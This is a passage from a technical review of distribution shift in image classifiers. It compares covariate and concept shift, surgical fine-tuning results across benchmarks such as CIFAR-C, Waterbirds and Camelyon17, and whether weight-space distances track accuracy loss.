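| Camelyon17 | Hospital that made the tissue images | Rarely | By assumption |
| CIFAR-C, ImageNet-C | Noise, blur and similar corruptions | Rarely | By assumption |
| Living-17, Entity-30 | Different kinds of animal or object within each class | No | By assumption |
| CIFAR-Flip | Every label, with the same images | Yes | No, it is concept shift |

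Chen and Xia propose a measure of concept shift that is defined even when source and target inputs don't overlap. It pairs source inputs with nearby target inputs and compares the label probabilities within each pair. However, covariate shift can then count as concept shift. At the clinic, the booking line raises the share of feverish patients from 26% to 50%, so 24% of the pairs must match a source patient without a fever, whose probability of influenza is 3%, to a target patient with one, whose probability is 69%. In its simplest version, the measure is 0.24 × 0.66, or about 0.16, even though $p(y \mid x)$ is the same.

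Generated images allow more control over overlap. In *Control+Shift*, Friedman and Chowers (2024) used an image generator that turns random numbers and a class label into realistic pictures. They trained classifiers on pictures from one region of the generator's input space (the source) and tested them on pictures from another (the target). In one version, each region is half of a sphere, so rotating the target by 45 degrees puts a quarter of it outside the source, and rotating it by 90 degrees puts half outside.

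Accuracy fell steadily as the overlap shrank, even when people could hardly see a difference between the pictures. In several models, it fell roughly in proportion to the average distance from each target picture to the nearest training picture. Doubling the number of training pictures made almost no difference, as expected if the problem is missing overlap, since more pictures from the same region still leave the other region empty. Randomly altering the training pictures, which extends the region they cover, helped, but Friedman and Chowers still saw accuracy drop by around 10%.

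### Accuracy before and after adaptation

The difference between a network's accuracy as deployed and its accuracy after refitting shows how far it was from near-best. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, measured this difference on nine shifts. They trained each network on a large source set, then fine-tuned it on a small labelled target set, in one case 1,000 corrupted images. They tuned either all the weights or only one part of the network. The table gives accuracy on other target images.

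| Target | Not adapted | All weights tuned | Best single part tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-C | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Living-17 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 86.2% | 92.3% | 95.6% |
| FMoW | 35.5% | 38.9% | 44.9% |
| Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |

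None of the networks had near-best accuracy. On CIFAR-C, using a small set of labels to find different weights for the same network raised accuracy by 30 points, so most of the errors came from the weights rather than from images too damaged to recognise. The hypothesis that flexible networks need little change fails on these corruptions. The likely reason is a lack of overlap between clean and corrupted images, since a network of this size can represent a rule that covers both.

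Waterbirds is a more serious problem for the hypothesis, because its source and target overlap. Most landbirds in the source photographs are on land and most waterbirds are on water, but the unusual combinations also occur, and the target contains every combination equally often. An expert could name the type of bird from almost any of the photographs, so $p(y \mid x)$ is nearly the same in the source and target, yet the network needed new weights. It could fit the few unusual source photographs by memorising them and rely on the background for the rest, so the source data did little to rule out classifying by background. The unadapted accuracies for Waterbirds and CelebA are below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so they are probably for the worst-served group, which would exaggerate the average loss.

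These networks date from 2022 or earlier and all classify images. The largest is CLIP ViT-B/16, pre-trained on captioned images, which Lee and colleagues used for Camelyon17 and FMoW. Its results suggest that broad pre-training reduces the need for new weights but doesn't remove it. Larger recent models are trained on far more kinds of input, so fewer shifts should fall outside their source data, and their losses on these benchmarks may be much smaller. The figures are also weak evidence about language models, which have different inputs and layers.

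### Source and target accuracy across models

Models that do better on source data usually do better on shifted data too. Tripuraneni and colleagues report that, in an earlier study of CIFAR-10 classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on the original test set went with about 1.7 extra points on CIFAR-10.1, a later set of similar photographs. The gap between the two accuracies therefore shrank by about 0.7 points for each point gained on the original set. Other researchers have found similar straight-line relations for many networks and data sets.

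For the random-feature model, Tripuraneni and colleagues derived an exact line of this kind, relating the source and target errors of networks of different widths. It is exact when the penalty is close to zero and every network has more hidden units than training examples. With a larger penalty the line is only approximate, and the relation does not hold for networks with fewer hidden units than examples.

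This regularity predicts stable accuracy without any information about weights, but the line compares many models on one known shift, while a detector follows one model, whose source accuracy stays the same, through shifts that nobody has labelled. The line also doesn't show whether refitting would help, since two models on the same line could be at different distances from their own best target accuracy.

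### Which layers have to change

Lee and colleagues found that the best part of the network to tune depended on the shift. Tuning the first block of layers worked best for corrupted images, a middle block for new kinds of animal or object within a class, and the last layer for changed labels or misleading features. On Camelyon17, where the hospitals' images differ in lighting, tuning only the first layer gave 95.6%, compared with 90.1% for the last layer. On FMoW, tuning the last three layers gave 44.9%, compared with 39.8% for the first three.

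Lee and colleagues explain part of this pattern with a two-layer network. Suppose a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix $A$ and leaves the labels unchanged, as some kinds of blur and brightness change do. If the first layer's weights are $B$, replacing them with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the corruption exactly, without changing the last layer. Tuning only the last layer may not be enough, because the first layer may already have discarded information that the last layer needs. If the shift instead multiplies every output by a constant, the last layer can correct it, but the first layer may not be able to.

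Tuning only some of the weights can also work better than tuning them all, because a small target set covers only some inputs. Full tuning fits both layers to the few available examples, and the new last layer may then fail on inputs missing from the target sample. Lee and colleagues proved that, for some shifts, full tuning therefore has a higher error throughout training, while tuning the first layer alone reaches zero error. The advantage of tuning fewer weights shrinks as the number of target examples grows.

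To test how well the necessary weight change can be located, Lee and colleagues added noise to one part of a network trained on CIFAR-10, then tuned each part in turn.

| Part tuned | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
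| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| All | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Detectors that refit only the last layer are best suited to shifts that act near the output, but blur and noise act near the input. When the damage was in the first block, the best last layer reached only 33.7%, while a repaired first block reached 92.5%.

Gradients can help find the right part when target labels are available. Lee and colleagues divided the length of the loss gradient for each set of weights by the length of those weights, and gave the sets with the highest ratios the highest learning rates. In the damaged networks, this ratio identified the damaged part. On the seven shifts they tested, the method did at least as well as tuning all the weights equally, but not as well as tuning each part separately and keeping the best result. Like plain distances, the ratio depends on how the weights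 are scaled. Rescaling a ReLU unit by a factor of 10 can make the ratio for its incoming weights 100 times smaller.

Updating weights without labels can greatly reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues adapted networks to a stream of unlabelled corrupted images by making their predictions more confident, and kept each update. Adapting all the weights reduced accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.5% to 1.8%, while adapting only the first block raised it to 49.0%. A detector that measured how far the fully adapted weights had moved would have picked up the damage caused by the adaptation, not a change that the target required.

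### Whether small weight changes go with small accuracy losses

Even when changing one part of a network is enough, the change can be large. In the brightness example, the first-layer weight has to double. Lee and colleagues compare accuracies, not distances, so their results show where networks need to change but not how far.

Within one network and one family of shifts, the needed change in weights and the loss of accuracy probably rise together, because a stronger corruption moves the inputs further from the source. The high correlations of the Projection Norm on corrupted CIFAR images are consistent with this, although the Projection Norm measures the change in weights from retraining on pseudo-labels, not the needed change. The two measures do not agree across different kinds of shift, and the table gives three covariate shifts in which they differ.

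| | Plain distance | Fisher-scaled distance | Accuracy, source to target | Best accuracy on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic's booking line | 0 | 0 | 90% to 83% | 83% |
| An unused input becomes active | 0.05 | 1.06 | 88% to 12% | 88% |
| Inputs double in size | 1.10 | 0.24 | 90% to 90% | 90% |

In the second row, the label is positive with log-odds of 2 whatever the inputs. One input is always 0 in the source and always 100 in the target. Its weight should be 0, but training happened to leave it at −0.05. This has no effect on the source, but on the target it subtracts 5 from the log-odds, so the classifier predicts the wrong label for most examples. The same thing happens on a larger scale with the corner pixels in a Bayesian network.

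The third row shows the opposite case. The classifier multiplies the input by a single weight to get the log-odds of a positive label. The true probability of a positive label is always 0.9, and the input is always 1 in the source and 2 in the target, so the best weight falls from 2.20 to 1.10. With the source weight, the classifier gives every target example a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9. It still predicts the right label as often as any classifier could, so halving the weight would improve its probabilities but not its accuracy.

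Unlike the plain distance, the Fisher-scaled distance ranks these last two shifts correctly, because it measures how much the predicted probabilities would change. Neither distance can detect the loss in the first row, where the needed change in weights is zero however the distance is scaled. To detect that loss, the clinic would have to estimate the error directly.
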